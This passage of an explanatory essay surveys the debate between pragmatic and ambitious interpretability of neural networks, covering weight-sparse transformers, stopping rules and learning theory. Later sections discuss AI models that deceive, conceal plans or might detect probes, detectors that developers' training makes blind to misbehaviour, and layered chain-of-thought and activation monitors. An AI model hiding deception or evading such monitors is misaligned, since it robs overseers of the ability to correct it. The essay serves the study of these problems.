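With a fixed limit, nobody has to estimate the probabilities and values that the stopping rule requires, and an enthusiastic researcher can't keep asking for one more month. But if discoveries of a certain kind usually take two months, two weeks without one is little evidence that there is nothing to find. The limit can still make sense if there are many other promising things to try, as the team believes. It also lets researchers spend another two weeks on the same problem with a different approach. Elsewhere in the post, the team describes the limit more loosely, as a point for deciding consciously whether to continue, and allows more time for work that takes longer to test.

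Lindsey's team explores more freely. One of its projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things without a clear goal for a month or two before noticing that the main direction in which the model's activations varied seemed to represent this character. This direction became known as the "assistant vector". Only at that point did they have a specific task, to test whether holding the activations at a high value in this direction makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. They might well have stopped too early if they had set a two-week limit with one extension.

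Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can justify this. The group's five members have good judgement about which ideas to follow, and they examine new models before almost anyone else. They are therefore more likely to find something interesting, which means a higher detection chance in the stopping rule. This seems plausible, but the assistant vector is one success, and we rarely hear about the months of exploration that produce no results.

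The computer scientist David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that Venetian glassmakers were selling in 1600. In 1609 Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope, and the city's senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships fifty miles away. Then, with no practical reason to do so, he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

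A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised his text to mention the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the sun. The corrected story still supports research with no practical use, but Galileo had a question in mind before he looked.

Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may lead to the most important discoveries, and it wants part of the field to do it. But it thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. Whether this is true depends on how many people work on each kind of research, and the team admits that it finds it hard to tell how many work on complete reverse-engineering.

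### The reply from Leo Gao

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, gives two reasons to aim for full understanding. The first is that full understanding makes faults easier to find. Programmers can look for a fault by printing a few values as a program runs, but each value reveals little and may mislead them. When they switch to a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, they often notice at once that several of their assumptions are wrong. Gao expects understanding a model to help in the same way, especially when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

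His second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. A comment on Google DeepMind's post gives an example. Researchers can force a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. This is a good way to reveal what current models conceal, but a more capable model may check for it.

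Gao's argument is a strong one for understanding why methods work, but what researchers learn about one network's parts may not carry over to the next network either. Google DeepMind's team is wary of studying very small models for this reason, since the findings may be quirks of those models. The argument is therefore strongest for mechanisms that many networks share.

Gao also thinks ambitious researchers can measure their progress. They can predict a feature's activations from its description alone, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and see whether the model performs worse. To check a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao and his colleagues can think of, so they use weaker tests and try to make them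 stricter over time.

The zeros show that the field has a long way to go, and the test gives researchers a way to tell when they get there. But while every method scores zero, the test can't show whether this year's methods are better than last year's. Researchers have to rely on weaker tests for that, and Google DeepMind's team spent months improving a weak measure without learning much. Gao also sees a problem with incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test gets results that look no more impressive than older ones.

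### Networks designed to be easier to read

Gao's optimism comes partly from a new way of training networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformer language models, the type of network behind chatbots, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers have a better chance of following them.

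The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model with the same overall loss. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance dropped sharply.

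One task is to close quoted text in Python with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The team spent about a day on each of the three circuits it worked out by hand, which it had chosen because they looked simple.

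Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It detects opening brackets and averages over all the text so far. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. With these made-up numbers, the circuit gives the following results.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Length | Average | Closing brackets |
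|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 (right) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 (right) |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 (wrong) |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 (wrong) |

The team predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the model made them. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on very long lists. This supports Gao's view that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to other networks, although here it carried over only from one small model to others. Google DeepMind's team would also accept a correct prediction like this as a proxy task.

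Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the team has had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Gao also writes that neurons picked at random from these models are generally not nearly as easy to interpret as the circuits. However, a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one by one, which is not true of dense models.

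In OpenAI's announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team calls its approach "a very ambitious bet". It hopes to eventually train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The team has also tried to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, when the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, with colons, had a weaker effect.

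Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If they do, claim (b) is true of those tasks, and results from small models that close brackets can't rule that out.

A comment under Gao's post argues that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even if a person only had to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time, she would still have to take account of everything in the network to show that nothing hidden elsewhere makes her answer wrong. If we settle for a good argument instead of certainty, the commenter doesn't see why we should still call the work ambitious.

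The objection about hidden structure is the most serious because it applies to safety questions, where an exception could be disastrous. But some good arguments are stronger than others, and a circuit that passes causal scrubbing on all kinds of text supports an answer much better than a steering vector that happens to work. The commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and wants researchers to continue them, so the commenter and Gao disagree more about what to hope for than about what to do next.

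### Does measuring by tasks crowd out understanding?

Some critics accept that researchers need feedback but worry about what the field will lose if it judges all research by performance on tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, distinguishes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen result, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Yogesh expects that a field that tries to keep both will end up using only the second, because methods that look inside a model take extra work and have to compete with methods that don't. The research that survives would then be whatever beat the simpler methods, even if other research taught us more.

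Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented in May 2026. It uses a language model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the sentence may describe something that isn't in the activation. Yogesh concludes that the method does not provide understanding, and may also fail as a safety tool because it could report thoughts the model never had.

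The worry is reasonable. Google DeepMind's team says that most insights into today's models are not useful in themselves and matter mainly as evidence that a method works. By this standard, a discovery about how a current model represents grammar would count for little. But the team's decision about sparse autoencoders does not quite fit the criticism, because the team still values them for discovering things nobody expected. Yogesh also does not name any line of research that ended because it lost to a simpler method. Yogesh wants researchers to commit to one scoreboard, but the whole field does not have to choose the same one.

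### What could the unexplained part hide?

A pharmacologist who doesn't know how paracetamol relieves pain can still count how many patients get better. In AI safety, though, the unexplained part of a network may matter more than its size suggests. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, and our explanation is completely wrong about those prompts, so its loss on them is 10 points too high. This raises the average loss by only 0.00001. On the scale from earlier, where the loss is 2.0 normally and 10.0 without the layer, the explanation would still recover more than 99.999% of the loss.

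Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might let us systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Nanda replied in 2025 with *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe, because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal workings would be much harder to fake. He now thinks this argument applies a stricter standard to methods that study only behaviour than to interpretability. Researchers may find evidence of deception inside a model, but proving there is none is very hard, and he doesn't know whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

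One comment on his post suggests getting around this by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception it might contain. A reply points out that no explanation so far covers more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it is meant to explain. According to another reply, the part that researchers think they understand may not be safe. The labels for features may be slightly inaccurate, the features' exact strengths could carry extra information, and many pieces that each make sense could do something unexpected together. A model without its unexplained part may also be much less capable.

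Developers who use a detector to improve a model may end up with a model whose misbehaviour the detector can't see, a problem astronomers don't face when they study a planet's orbit. This can happen unintentionally, because each change that makes the detector report less misbehaviour looks like an improvement. The unexplained part of the network is then not a random sample, and a detector's good record on earlier models is a poor guide to how well it will work on the next one. A comment on Gao's post describes this as the main limit of pragmatic methods, and suggests that deeper understanding would be harder to get around and would help developers correct the cause of the misbehaviour.

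Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised his view as being that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda doesn't expect any field to provide certainty, and he wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose one safeguard monitors a model's chain of thought, another monitors its activations, and each misses 20% of attempts to deceive. Together they miss only 4% if they fail independently, but still 20% if the same attempts fool both. A method that covers only part of a network can therefore be very useful, as long as it doesn't miss the same attempts as the other safeguards.

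Partial understanding is enough to make a dangerous model easier to catch. It can't support a guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone, but ambitious interpretability is a long way from supporting one too. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn in AI Frontiers that short explanations leave out rare cases, and this applies to both approaches.

### A theory of how networks learn

A good theory of training might change the choice between the two approaches. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that one is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They think the main obstacle is complexity, since everything about training can be measured. They want mathematical laws that predict overall quantities, such as a network's performance, without describing every weight.

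One success concerns the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. In an ordinary setup, the best rate gets lower as networks get wider, so engineers would have to find it again for each size. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now find it on a small network and use it for a large one, without knowing what any neuron does. Different networks can also behave similarly. For example, some image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

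A theory of this kind answers different questions than interpretability does. It might predict how well a network will perform after training, but it would not explain why the network refused a particular request. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and want each field to help the other.

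The theory could also help interpretability researchers judge how much their failed searches mean. Many of their methods assume that features correspond to directions and that only a few are active at a time. If the theory showed when training produces such features, researchers would know whether a sparse autoencoder could have found what they were looking for. This is only a hope so far. Researchers don't yet know how widely networks resemble one another, and the answer depends on how they measure resemblance. And a theory that predicts averages would not by itself find the one prompt in a million on which a model is dangerous.

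### Cheaper searches

Automated researchers would change how much human time interpretability takes. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each simple circuit. At that rate, 400 people working 250 days a year would take a year to work out 100,000 circuits. The team expects the circuits of capable models to be extremely large and thinks people may need automated help to make sense of them. Google DeepMind's team already considers it progress that AI agents can carry out some kinds of investigation.

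Under the stopping rule, if each attempt in the original example took a tenth of the resources, we should stop after 44 failures instead of 21. The effect is larger for unpromising methods. A method with a 1% chance of detection was not worth trying even once before, but with this reduction we should give up on it only after 219 failures. A team that gives up on complete understanding today because of claim (d) may therefore have good reason to return to it in a few years, even if nothing else has changed.

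But a thousand agents, like a thousand researchers, would tend to fail together if they all used the same methods. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of simple parts for describing a network's computations is holding back automated interpretability. If so, more agents will not help much until someone finds better parts, which is a reason for people to keep doing ambitious work now. Nanda says he can't reason well about what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would achieve, and he limits his pessimism to research by humans.

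Even when agents make searches easy to run, people still have to check the results. An agent might produce an explanation that no person can follow, or report no sign of deception after a search that would probably have missed it. Researchers could estimate the chance of a miss by training hidden aims into some models and counting how often the agents find them.
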